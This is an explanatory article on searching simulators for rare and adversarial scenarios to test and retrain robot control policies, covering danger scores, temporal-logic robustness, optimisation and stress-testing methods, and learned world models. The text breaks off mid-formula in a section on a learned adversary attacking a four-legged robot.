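# Searching simulators for rare and adversarial scenarios to train cautious robots

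## What the method is and why rare failures need it

Failure search in simulation is a way of testing and training robots. Engineers run a robot's control program in a simulated world, and a search algorithm varies the conditions until the robot does harm or breaks some other stated requirement. The engineers then train the program on the conditions that caused the failure and run the search again. The method is used mainly for failures too rare to turn up in ordinary testing. It aims to make robots more careful as well as better at handling emergencies. A careful delivery robot, for example, slows before a blind corner even though nobody is behind it on almost every trip.

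The learned control program is usually called a policy. It takes in what the robot senses, along with any instruction from a person, and outputs actions such as wheel speeds or joint movements. Some policies learn by imitation, copying what a human expert did in similar situations. Others learn by reinforcement. The policy tries actions, a formula gives the outcomes a numerical score called the reward, and training shifts the policy towards whatever collects the most reward over a whole run. The formula therefore determines which trade-offs the robot makes, and the people who write it do not always notice the trade-offs they have built in.

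A simulator computes how the world would respond to the policy's actions, a fraction of a second at a time. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, and a tester can replay them as often as needed. But a search can't find anything the simulator leaves out. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that popular traffic simulators typically move the surrounding vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded journeys, and so miss much of the variety of human driving.

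A scenario is one concrete setting of the simulator in which a policy runs. Scenario parameters are the numbers that define it, such as where the objects stand, how slippery the floor is, how bright the light is, and when a person walks in. Researchers who study automatically designed training environments call a scenario a "level". Domain randomisation, a common way to prepare a policy for variety, draws training scenarios at random from a fixed distribution, so the policy trains on many floors and kinds of light instead of one.

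A run counts as a failure if it breaks a stated safety rule or, in studies that measure only task success, a stated task requirement. One recorded run is enough to show that a system breaks a rule of the form "this bad event never happens", as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. The drawback of such rules is that a robot that never moves will usually satisfy them.

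### A robot at a blind corner

Take a robot with 3 m left to go before a blind corner. It can cover them at 1.5 m/s, which takes 2 seconds, or at 0.5 m/s, which takes 6. When something appears in its path, the robot needs 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 1.5 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

which comes to 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05 m at the higher speed and 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18 m at the lower one. On one pass in 10,000, a person steps out 0.6 m ahead and stays there. The slow robot stops with about 0.4 m to spare. The fast robot is still moving at nearly 1.2 m/s when it reaches the person.

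Suppose the reward is −1 for every second and −1,000 for a collision. Averaged over all passes, the fast approach then earns −2 for time and −0.1 for the rare collision, or −2.1 in total, while the slow approach earns −6. So a policy trained by domain randomisation, with the person appearing as seldom as in reality, should learn to go fast. That is the correct behaviour under this reward, because the collision penalty equals only 1,000 seconds of the robot's time, less than 17 minutes, which is too small to justify slowing down for a collision that happens in one pass in 10,000.

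Caution means giving up some speed or task success to lower the risk of harm, whether by slowing, keeping distance, stopping or asking someone. Slowing to 0.5 m/s before anyone is in sight is caution, and it adds 4 seconds to every pass. Braking harder is a matter of skill, since a brake that managed 4 m/s² would stop the fast robot in 0.58 m, just short of the person, without adding any time to the other 9,999 passes. Quicker reactions alone would not be enough, because the fast robot needs 0.75 m to stop even with no delay. The distinction matters when interpreting experiments because either skill or caution can reduce collisions after retraining, and a policy that has learned to brake harder may not be any more careful at the next corner.

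Ordinary training does not reliably produce caution. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) trained a program on images of handwritten digits. Naming the digit correctly earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and another action, which served as a request for help, always earned 0.25. They then showed the program pictures of clothing. A version that took the action with the highest predicted reward chose the help action less than 2% of the time. A version trained to do well under the most pessimistic of many reward estimates chose it in 29% to 89% of cases, depending on how the test presented the images. The uncertainty in that experiment comes from unfamiliar pictures, whereas the robot at the corner could have exact odds and still hurry. In both cases, the learner acts incautiously because that action has the highest estimated reward.

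How cautious a vehicle should be at a blind corner is also an open question in automated driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduces the driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, describes assuming the worst possible scenario as the extreme form of being careful. Its rules instead let a vehicle assume that other road users will not behave unreasonably. Even so, according to *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023), the rules may require speeds below 10 km/h near hidden areas before any pedestrian has appeared.

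### The loop

Engineers first specify which scenario parameters may vary, over what ranges, and what counts as a failure. In the corner example, the parameters might be when the person appears and how far ahead of the robot, and any contact would count as a failure. A search algorithm then proposes scenarios, runs the policy in each, and uses the results to choose the next ones. Researchers often call this algorithm an adversary because it searches for scenarios that make the robot fail. An adversary can also be a second learned policy that shoves the robot or steers the other cars.

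The next step is to retrain the policy, usually on a mixture of the failures and ordinary scenarios, and then search for failures in the new policy. The search must be repeated because training that removes one weakness can leave others in place or create new ones, and because the policy may have overfitted, meaning that it only fit the particular failures it was trained on. Some methods choose new scenarios during training, for instance by regret, which is the gap between the best achievable return in a scenario and the current policy's return.

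### Why waiting for a failure does not work

Running the policy many times under realistic conditions and counting the failures is the obvious alternative, but it takes many runs when failures are rare. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *N* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*. For *p* = 1/10,000 and *N* = 30,000 this is about 5%, so after 30,000 clean runs a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000. In general, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *N* clean runs is about 3/*N*. A thousand clean runs would be a respectable trial for a physical robot, yet a policy that fails once in 10,000 runs would pass it about 90% of the time.

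A 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting someone matters once robots are at work. If a hundred robots each round the corner a hundred times a day at 1.5 m/s, they make 10,000 passes and hit someone about once a day.

Simulated runs are quick and inexpensive, but random testing often needs too many of them to find a rare failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained policies to keep a simulated humanoid standing. The median policy fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester drawing starting positions at random would have needed more than 300,000 episodes, more than training itself had taken, for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. The expected wait for the first fall was 77 hours of computing. The same team also compared 50 versions of a humanoid policy saved at different points in training. Under random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the test could not rank those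 36, although their true failure rates differed.

Stricter requirements make the amount of testing impractical. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving, so the manufacturer must drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that the car is worth deploying. In aviation, the event of interest may have a probability of one in a billion per encounter. A reliable estimate of that probability takes billions of simulated encounters, as Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) observe in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

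DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, written for people who must vouch for drones, robots and autonomous vessels, argues that a test campaign can use most of its runs on uneventful scenarios and still reveal very little about how likely failure is. Targeted search directs more of those runs at scenarios where failure is likely. Any estimate of the failure rate still depends on a faithful simulator and a sound estimate of how often each scenario occurs in real operation.

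### Three questions for a tester

Corso and colleagues separate three tasks that "search for failures" can mean. Here, *x* is a sequence of disturbances (gusts, sensor errors, the movements of other people), *p*(*x*) is its probability, and *f*(*x*) is the resulting run. Falsification means finding any *x* for which *f*(*x*) breaks the safety rule. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the sequence with the largest *p*(*x*) among those that break it. Failure probability estimation means estimating the total probability of the sequences that break it. For the fast robot at the corner, falsification would return some case of a person stepping out too close. The most likely failure is the person at 0.6 m with nothing else unusual, and the failure probability is 1 in 10,000.

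The tasks serve different purposes. Falsification is the natural way to get training examples, but some of them can be useless. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. A search can nearly always produce such a crash, and no driver could have avoided it. Searching for likely failures ranks these cases lower, provided that the model of disturbances is sound. Deciding whether to release the robot requires the probability of failure, which can't be estimated by simply counting the failures found, because the search is designed to find failures. Importance sampling, which draws rare cases more often than they occur and then reweights the results, is the usual way to estimate the true rate.

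None of the tasks requires knowledge of how the policy works inside, which is a large part of their appeal for neural networks. The methods in the survey need only the ability to run the system and observe it. They can find failures but cannot fully establish that none exist. Formal verification can prove that a system has no failures, but it considers every possible execution and often does not scale to large systems. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers both approaches, with falsification and probability estimation as the part that relies on sampling.

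### From aircraft to cars to robots

Much of this practice comes from aviation. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Starting in the 1980s, its testers used radar records to build statistical models of how aircraft behave near one another, and ran the system in encounters generated from those models. They also constructed worst cases by varying climb rates, accelerations and miss distances.

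The successor system, ACAS X, replaces most of the hand-written rules with a table of scores that a computer works out in advance from a reward. Like the robot's reward at the corner, this one combines a large penalty for a collision with small penalties, here for disturbing the pilots. Katz and colleagues report that tuning it took 15 months of alternating between simulated evaluation and changes to the logic. This is the same loop used to train a robot, with a table in place of the neural network.

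Lee and colleagues automated the search for near-collisions in simulations of prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A reinforcement-learning algorithm controlled the simulated pilots' manoeuvres. It earned reward for bringing two aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and more reward for likelier manoeuvres. It found such a near-collision from 18 of 100 starting situations. Random sampling with the same computing time found none.

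In some of the 18, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated up or down towards the other as they were about to pass. ACAS X could have caught more of these by warning earlier, but it would then have issued more alerts in ordinary flight, and the team judged the manoeuvre too rare to justify that. Needless alerts tire pilots and make them distrust the system. Aviation engineers were weighing the drawbacks of too much caution well before anyone used this method to train robots.

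Automated driving supplied a vocabulary for describing test scenarios. Makers of driver-assistance systems used to prove safety by driving many test kilometres, but Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, argue that this is no longer economically acceptable for higher levels of automation. They propose varying the situations deliberately and describing them at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes a situation in words that experts can discuss, such as "a car is driving behind a truck in the right-hand of two lanes on a motorway bend". A logical scenario expresses the situation as parameters with ranges, such as lane width, curve radius and the position of each vehicle. It also includes conditions, such as the truck being ahead of the car, and can include probabilities. A concrete scenario gives every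 parameter a single value, which a simulator needs in order to run it. A search algorithm needs a logical scenario, which defines the space to search. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) lists the assurance of automated motorway driving among the uses of logical scenarios.

In robotics, the loop now runs on learned policies, but it often starts from failures the robot has already had. When a robot fails in the real world, the system in *F4R* (2026) identifies the earliest step that went wrong, rebuilds the relevant conditions in simulation and randomises around them. It then retrains the policy on successful corrections and redeploys it. In *RoboCoEvo* (2026), an AI agent edits observed failures in the simulator into new variants of the same kind, and each round of retraining keeps the experience from earlier rounds. Because both systems depend on past failures, they would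 probably miss a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 passes until it had hurt someone. Both also measure failed tasks rather than harm, so they are good evidence that a robot can learn from reconstructed failures, but they don't show whether it becomes more cautious.

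## Describing a scenario and scoring its danger

To find hazards before they hurt anyone, a search has to cover scenarios that nobody has recorded. The size of the search depends on what it can vary, and it needs a score for how close each run came to harm to guide it.

### Fixed settings and step-by-step disturbances

Some scenario parameters keep one value for a whole run. At the blind corner, for example, combining ten possible moments for the person to step out with ten possible distances gives 100 scenarios, which is few enough to run them all.

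A small change in one parameter can make a robot fail. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) varied only the angle of a bottle in a simulated scene. They tested a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a robot policy that is built on a vision-language model and outputs actions based on images and an instruction. The model succeeded in every run with the bottle at −60° and in none at −80°.

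Disturbances are different because the adversary chooses them again at every time step. Suppose that every tenth of a second the person at the corner either stands still or steps in one of four directions. The fast approach lasts 2 seconds, or 20 steps, so there are 5^20 possible sequences (about 95 trillion). The slow approach lasts 6 seconds, or 60 steps, so there are 5^60, a 42-digit number. Corso and colleagues call this exponential growth the biggest drawback of methods that search over whole sequences directly.

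Coarser time steps shrink the space. If the person can change direction only twice a second, the fast approach has 625 possible sequences, but none of them has the person stepping out and jumping back within half a second. Some methods therefore search over the time resolution as well.

### Turning danger into a number

A pass-or-fail result can't guide a search when almost every run passes. If the fast robot meets one person at 3 m and another at 1.2 m, it touches neither and both runs pass, but a graded danger score shows that the second run was much closer to a collision.

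For collisions, a common score is the miss distance, the smallest gap between the robot and the person during the run. Another is time to collision, the current gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a person is 0.6 m ahead, the time to collision is 0.4 seconds for a robot closing at 1.5 m/s and 1.2 seconds for one closing at 0.5 m/s. This score can be misleading, because it is infinite for a robot that drives alongside someone at a constant gap of 5 cm.

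Robot arms have to touch things, so contact force, which distinguishes a light touch from a hard impact, is often more informative for them than distance. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) lists excessive force among the quantities that robot-arm safety benchmarks already measure. But force is zero in every run without contact, so it can't guide a search towards its first collision.

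### A rule for the blind corner

Many safety requirements concern the order or duration of events, such as holding a glass until it stands on the table. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. It applies operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to quantities that vary over time. Let *d*(*t*) be the distance in metres between the robot and the person at time *t*. The rule "always keep 0.3 m from a person" then reads

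always: *d*(*t*) − 0.3 ≥ 0

where "always" runs from the moment the person appears to the end of the run. The rule's robustness is a number for how comfortably a run satisfies it. Because "always" is only as true as its worst moment, the robustness is the smallest margin:

robustness = minimum over *t* of (*d*(*t*) − 0.3)

*Graph-Based Convexification of Nested Signal Temporal Logic Constraints for Trajectory Optimization* (2023) uses the same construction to keep an autonomous system away from an obstacle. The value is positive if the robot kept the rule and negative if it broke it.

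Suppose the fast robot rounds the corner twice. A person appears 1.40 m ahead on one pass and 1.10 m ahead on the other, and stands still both times. The robot reacts after 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1.5 m/s², as before.

| Time since the person appeared | Near miss: distance | Near miss: margin | Breach: distance | Breach: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.40 m | +1.10 m | 1.10 m | +0.80 m |
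| 0.2 s (braking begins) | 1.10 m | +0.80 m | 0.80 m | +0.50 m |
| 0.7 s | 0.54 m | +0.24 m | 0.24 m | −0.06 m |
| 1.2 s (robot stops) | 0.35 m | +0.05 m | 0.05 m | −0.25 m |

The near miss has a robustness of +0.05 m and the breach −0.25 m, although the robot touches nobody in either run. With the person 0.6 m ahead, the slow robot scores about +0.12 m, while the fast robot hits them and scores −0.30 m. This is the lowest score the rule allows, because distance can't fall below zero, so a light touch and a blow at full speed score the same. A search for the most harmful collisions would also need to account for impact speed or force.

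*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) defines robustness as the largest disturbance a signal can tolerate before the verdict on the rule changes. In the near miss, an error of less than 5 cm in the distance would not change the verdict. The paper's example rule requires a signal to rise above 10 within two time units of falling below −10. Two signals comply, but a little noise makes one of them fail. Slides from Toyota Research Institute of North America give the robustness of the two signals as 5 and 0.5.

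The robustness of a longer rule is calculated from the robustness of its parts. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "eventually" takes the value at the best moment instead of the worst. To rule out a robot that never moves, a tester might add "and eventually reach the door". Taking the minimum can then mean comparing margins in different units, such as 4 seconds and 0.05 m, which are not comparable. According to Corso and colleagues, quantities with large values can dominate the score, and rescaling them requires ranges that the tester may not know in advance.

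Robustness also ignores how long a breach lasts. Huang and colleagues instead give a pass-or-fail verdict each time a rule applies, for instance at every grasp, and record how long each violation continues. In their tests of seven robot policies on simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks, some runs completed the task but broke safety rules, and policies with higher success rates were not necessarily safer. These verdicts suit an audit, but they don't show how close each pass came to failure, which would help a search.

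### Keeping scenarios believable

Searching only for the lowest robustness tends to produce absurd scenarios, such as a person who appears from nowhere 1 cm in front of the robot. Bounds on each parameter remove the simplest cases, but they still let a person jump the length of a corridor between two time steps, since both positions lie within the bounds. Limiting how fast parameters can change prevents this. For example, a person with a top speed of 2 m/s can move only 0.2 m in a tenth of a second. A limit on acceleration also excludes someone who reverses direction at full speed on every step.

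Values that are reasonable separately can still make an impossible scene, such as a box halfway inside a table. The tester can discard the scene or repair it, for example by moving the box the shortest distance that frees it. Repair avoids discarding the scene, but it may also move the box out of the robot's way, so the tester has to score the danger of the repaired scene.

Likelihood penalties treat plausibility as a matter of degree. Corso and colleagues give the form

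adjusted score = danger score − λ × *p*(*x*)

where a lower danger score means a less safe run, *p*(*x*) is the probability of the disturbance sequence, and the search looks for the lowest total. A larger λ favours likelier sequences. Penalties can also encode rules of conduct. Qin and colleagues (2019), whose work the survey describes, penalised simulated drivers for breaking traffic laws, which pushes the adversary towards trouble that a law-abiding driver could cause.

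Scoring a scenario involves a trade-off between criticality, meaning how dangerous it is, and validity, meaning how well it represents something that could happen. If the score penalizes implausible scenarios heavily, the search returns mild, familiar near misses, while a light penalty lets through crashes that engineers dismiss as unrealistic. Corso and colleagues describe a score that avoids part of this trade-off by ranking runs by danger until one breaks the rule, and ranking the failures by probability alone. But the probabilities come from records or expert judgement, and both are weakest for rare events. If the records contain nobody stepping out of a particular doorway, a model fitted to them may give that event almost no probability, and the search will rank a real hazard last.

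### Which failures the robot could have avoided

A believable scenario may still leave the robot no safe option. According to the Toyota slides, "never crash" is not a sufficient requirement, which raises the question of how to complete "never crash unless". A failure is feasible if some policy could have handled the scenario safely.

When the person appears 0.6 m ahead, the robot must stop within 0.3 m to keep the 0.3 m rule, and it can brake in that distance from any speed up to about 0.69 m/s. The fast robot's collision is therefore a feasible failure. If the person appears 0.25 m ahead, the robot breaks the rule at once, whatever its speed. It could still stop before touching them from speeds up to about 0.6 m/s, so the same scenario is infeasible under the distance rule but feasible under a no-contact rule.

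Where the check starts matters even more. Once the person is 0.6 m away, the fast robot cannot avoid the collision, so a check that started then would label the failure infeasible. But the robot could still have slowed down three metres before the corner. Testers who examine only the last second before impact will discard the failures that could be used to train caution and keep those that require better braking or steering.

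A safe run in the same scenario is direct evidence that a failure was avoidable. STRIVE, a tool for generating driving scenarios, redirects another road user into conflict with the tested car and computes a "solution" path that avoids the conflict. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) used it to produce pairs of conflicts and solutions for 158 scenes. A solution is weaker evidence if it was worked out with full knowledge of the other road user's movements, because a robot that knew about the person at the corner could simply wait for them to pass. Stronger evidence comes from a policy that relies on the robot's own sensors, avoids the failure and still gets through ordinary passes. Failing to find a solution does not prove that none exists. Whether a scenario is solvable also matters in training, because a robot learns little from an unsolvable one. Regret helps here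 because it is zero when even the best policy can do no better.

### Learned simulators that expect success

All these scores depend on the simulator computing the right outcome. Engineers usually build a conventional simulator's scenes by hand, but a world model avoids much of that work. It is a neural network that predicts what a robot or car will see next, given what it sees now and the actions it takes. It learns from recordings, most of which end well because test drivers usually brake in time and robot datasets consist largely of successful demonstrations. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* calls the result survivorship bias, because the model learns what follows a dangerous moment mainly from cases that ended safely.

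That study took 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes and gave each model an image from shortly before impact, along with the path the car actually drove. Half a second before the collision, two existing models, Vista and GEM, predicted a crash in only 9% and 12% of cases. In nearly two-thirds of the scenes, the predicted car left its given path or the gap between the vehicles stopped closing. In some of the remaining scenes, the other vehicle vanished. A new model, which took about half its training clips from accident videos, predicted the crash in 86% of cases. Its training also gave extra weight to surrounding road users, so the accident videos may not explain the whole improvement.

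The new model was slightly more prone to false alarms. On 50 uneventful clips from the same accident collection, it predicted a collision 8% of the time, compared with 2% for each of the other models. The researchers also moved a pedestrian dummy across the path of a real van and used the models' predictions to choose between braking and driving on. After the dummy had started to cross, Vista's predictions led to braking only 30% of the time, while the new model's led to braking every time. Before the crossing, when driving on was correct, Vista's predictions led to that choice in every case and the new model's in 90%. The new model's three errors were all cases of braking too early.

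Robot world models have the same bias. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) altered successful actions so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing an object too soon, and then checked whether the predicted video showed a failure. Further training on mostly successful runs raised one model's completion rate on normal tasks from 14% to 92%, but lowered the share of altered actions it showed failing from 48.7% to 23.1%. A larger version showed only 12.8% failing, both before and after the extra training, so greater size did not solve the problem.

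Failure search depends on locating the boundary between success and failure, and world models make that boundary less sharp. Zhang and colleagues compared seven world models with a conventional simulator on 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions. In 95.2% of the comparisons, the world model understated the change in the policy's success rate. For the bottle that reduced the success rate from 100% to 0%, four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of 20 percentage points.

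Training on failures helps, but it can also make a model predict failure for runs that succeed. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a released model on 484 action sequences that had failed in simulation, and it rated 79% of them as successes. They then altered successful runs, executed each altered version to see whether it worked, and retrained the model on these versions. The figure fell to 30%, though it was as high as 43% in other retrained copies. The share of successful runs wrongly predicted to fail rose from about 31% to 38%. On another group of tasks, the retrained model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99% of successes as failures, so it barely distinguished the two.

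For 65 of 71 failed attempts by a real robot arm to move a cup, the predicted outcome resembled success. That count comes from an automatic image comparison, which appears to overcount successes. In a separate set of 15 failures, it classed 13 predictions as successes, while human raters classed 8 as successes. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that baseline predictions overstated success most for policies that often failed, because the generated videos showed completed grasps where the real ones missed. Its own model reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

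An optimistic simulator makes the search miss hazards and lets a policy in training hurry without penalty. Rerunning the reported failures in a conventional simulator or on hardware can expose false alarms, but it can't find failures that the world model wrongly predicted as successes. To find those, testers also have to rerun some of the scenarios that the world model rated as safe.

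## Searching for a failure

Once a tester has a simulator and a danger score, they still have to decide which scenario to run next. The simplest approach is to draw scenarios at random. This only requires being able to run the simulator and tell whether each run passed or failed. The runs don't depend on one another, so a tester can spread them over many computers. However, random sampling doesn't use a near miss in one run to choose the next. Other search methods do use earlier results to choose later scenarios, but most of them require more from the simulator.

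### Searching over whole scenarios

Bayesian optimisation suits simulators that are slow to run. After each run, the algorithm fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to all the danger scores so far. For any untried scenario, the model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty, which is larger far from the scenarios already tried. The algorithm then combines the two numbers to choose the next run. One common rule is

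priority = predicted score − κ × uncertainty

where the scenario with the lowest priority value goes next, and a larger κ favours unexplored scenarios. Take two candidates scored by robustness, so that lower means more dangerous. The first has a prediction of +0.20 m with an uncertainty of 0.05 m, and the second +0.50 m with an uncertainty of 0.40 m. With κ = 2 their priorities are +0.10 and −0.30, so the algorithm runs the second, even though the first has the more dangerous prediction. It then refits the model and chooses again.

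Bayesian optimisation only needs the simulator to return a score at the end of each run. Corso and colleagues consider it a natural choice when runs take a lot of computation or when repeating a scenario can give a different score. It works poorly with many parameters or many runs. Doubling the number of runs makes a standard Gaussian process take about eight times as long to fit. The distance and timing of a person at the corner are two parameters. If the person can also change speed and direction every tenth of a second during the 2-second approach, that adds 40 more. One remedy in the survey is to keep a coarse model of the whole space and build finer models of the promising regions. A model that expects neighbouring scenarios to score alike can also miss a narrow band of failures.

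Covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, does without a model of the score. It keeps a Gaussian distribution over scenarios, which is easiest to picture as a cloud of points, and moves the cloud towards danger:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the Gaussian.
2. Run them all and rank them by danger score.
3. Shift the centre of the Gaussian to a weighted average of the most dangerous scenarios.
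4. Reshape the Gaussian so that it stretches in the directions where those scenarios lay. Enlarge it if recent shifts of the centre point the same way, and shrink it if they cancel out.
5. Draw the next batch.

Suppose the cloud is centred on a person appearing 2.0 m ahead of the fast robot, and the first batch puts the person at 2.6, 2.3, 2.1, 1.9, 1.7 and 1.5 m. The three most dangerous distances average 1.7 m, which becomes the new centre if they have equal weight. The robot breaks the 0.3 m rule whenever the person appears closer than 1.35 m, so the search should reach a failure within a few batches. If the search also varies how slippery the floor is, and the worst runs combine short distances with slippery floors, the cloud stretches diagonally and later batches vary the two together. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016) is a tutorial on the method.

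Because CMA-ES uses only the ranking of scores, multiplying every score by ten changes nothing. But if a whole batch ties, as happens with contact force before any run makes contact, the ranking can't guide the search. The cloud also has a single centre, so the search tends to converge on one kind of failure. Like Bayesian optimisation, CMA-ES searches over entire disturbance sequences, which becomes impractical as runs get longer.

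Some searches are small enough for a much simpler method. *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) searches for the broken joints that would most harm a three-fingered robot hand that turns a valve. Its greedy search disables each joint in turn, keeps the most harmful one disabled, and then finds the most harmful second joint to disable with it. With nine joints and two breakages, this takes 17 evaluations, while testing every pair takes 36. The greedy choice is not always the worst pair, but the researchers needed only a pair hard enough to train on. They chose not to use a neural network as the adversary because it would make only one decision per run, choosing the joints.

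### Adaptive stress testing

When disturbances continue throughout a run, an adversary can choose each one in response to what the robot has just done. Adaptive stress testing, the method that Lee and colleagues used on aircraft collision avoidance, treats this as a decision problem. At every time step the adversary chooses a disturbance and receives a reward, and it learns by reinforcement, just as many robot policies do. Its reward has two parts:

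- at each step, log *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the disturbance it chose
- at the end of the run, a bonus if the system failed, or minus the miss distance if it did not

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the sequences that cause a failure, the most likely one gets the highest reward. Suppose the person at the corner stands still with probability 0.96 in any tenth of a second and steps in each of four directions with probability 0.01. Standing still then reduces the adversary's reward by 0.04, and a step reduces it by 4.6. A collision that needs two steps is 96 times more likely than one that needs three, and its reward is about 4.6 higher. If the person stands still for all 20 time steps, the adversary loses only 0.8, compared with 9.9 for a two-step collision. Ignoring the miss distance, the bonus therefore has to be at least about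 9, or the adversary will learn to keep the person still.

The simulator has to reset, advance one step at a time, and report how probable each disturbance was and whether the system has failed. This can be difficult with large software. Lee's team received the aircraft system as a compiled program whose internal memory they could not read, so they let the adversary choose the seed of the simulator's random-number generator at each step. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the algorithm can return to any earlier moment by replaying them. Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree of seed sequences. It follows a promising branch, adds a new seed at the end, plays out the rest of the run at random, and credits the result to every seed along the branch. Because similar seeds do not produce similar disturbances, success with one seed does not help the algorithm choose another.

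A neural network that receives the simulator's state can learn from similar situations. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared such a network with tree search on a simulated car nearing a crosswalk. Each adversary controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. The neural network found more probable collisions than tree search, in fewer simulator steps. Both exploited a flaw in the car's driving rule, which ignored anyone who had not yet entered the road.

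The car may be unable to prevent even a likely failure. In the crosswalk experiments of *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), the ordinary reward mostly produced collisions in which the car was not at fault, including one where the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it passed. The researchers then added a reward for responses by the car that were improper under the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules. In one failure found with this reward, the car did not stop at all for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it. That failure is more useful for training, although whether a response counts as improper depends on the accelerations that the tester assumes for cars and pedestrians.

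When Lee and colleagues searched with three aircraft instead of two, they found near-collisions from 25 of 100 starting situations. In several of these, the system told all three aircraft to follow the same climb rate, so they closed in on one another without separating vertically. This happened because the aircraft coordinate in pairs, and each had received conflicting messages from the other two. The system's developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

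The same team also ran two systems side by side and rewarded the adversary when only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting situations, the search found 28 near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with the older TCAS, and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. This method would also suit comparing a retrained robot with its old policy, because it targets failures that the old policy did not have.

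Reinforcement learning can need a large number of runs, and Corso and colleagues describe its training procedures as complex and sometimes brittle.

### Starting in a cheap simulator

A detailed simulator that renders camera images and runs the robot's full software may be too slow for thousands of training runs. Multi-fidelity search explores mostly in a faster, less accurate simulator and uses the accurate one to check and adapt what it finds. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first run adaptive stress testing in the fast simulator until it finds a failure. They then start the accurate simulator ten steps before the end of that failure and train an adversary to cause a collision from there. Each time it succeeds, they move the starting point four steps earlier, until the adversary can cause the collision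 from the beginning of the run.

The adversary doesn't have to copy the original failure, so it can adjust to differences between the simulators. If it finds no failure from several successive starting points, the algorithm discards the original as an artefact of the low-fidelity simulator. Most of these attempts begin near the end of the run, so they are short and ruling out a false failure takes little computation.

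The team tested this on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian at 25 mph. In the accurate simulator, the adversary either trained from scratch or continued from the adversary trained in the simulator that needs less compute.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Accurate steps, direct search | Cheap steps | Accurate steps, fresh adversary | Accurate steps, continued adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
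| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| All values rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No filtering of noisy sensor readings | 44,800 | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| No laser-scanner perception | 135,000 | 100,000 | 6,330 | not possible |

The two-stage search needs far fewer accurate steps, but steps in the fast, less accurate simulator also take time. In the sensor-filtering case, the search saves time only if a fast step takes less than about 38% as long as an accurate one, even with the continued adversary. Industrial simulators are slow enough to meet this condition easily. In NVIDIA's DriveSim, the method found a collision in 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours. Continuing the old adversary was faster where it worked, but in other trials it found no failure while a fresh one did. Koren and colleagues also warn that the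 approach can miss failures that have no close equivalent in the fast simulator. For robots, these could include failures caused by camera glare or soft ground, which a fast simulator is likely to leave out.

Information can also flow back from the accurate simulator to the faster, less accurate one. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) presents an algorithm that uses accurate results to correct its model of the faster simulator, and returns to that simulator when it reaches situations it has rarely sampled. Early in the search, it found up to six times as many failures per sample as a search in the accurate simulator alone, but the advantage disappeared as both algorithms learned the problem. The test world was a four-by-four grid with puddles, so the result is weak evidence of how well the algorithm would work on a robot.

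### A learned adversary for a walking robot

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest demonstration on a robot. It reports attacks on two policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One was a simple policy that walks without seeing the terrain, and the other was a much stronger one used in the winning entry to the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. The adversary was a neural network with the same observations as the policy it attacked. It could apply up to three kinds of disturbance: speed and turning commands, errors in the robot's estimate of its orientation, and outside forces.

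At each step the adversary received

reward = −1 (while the robot has not failed) + *a* × tilt + *b* × shaking + *c* × excess torque

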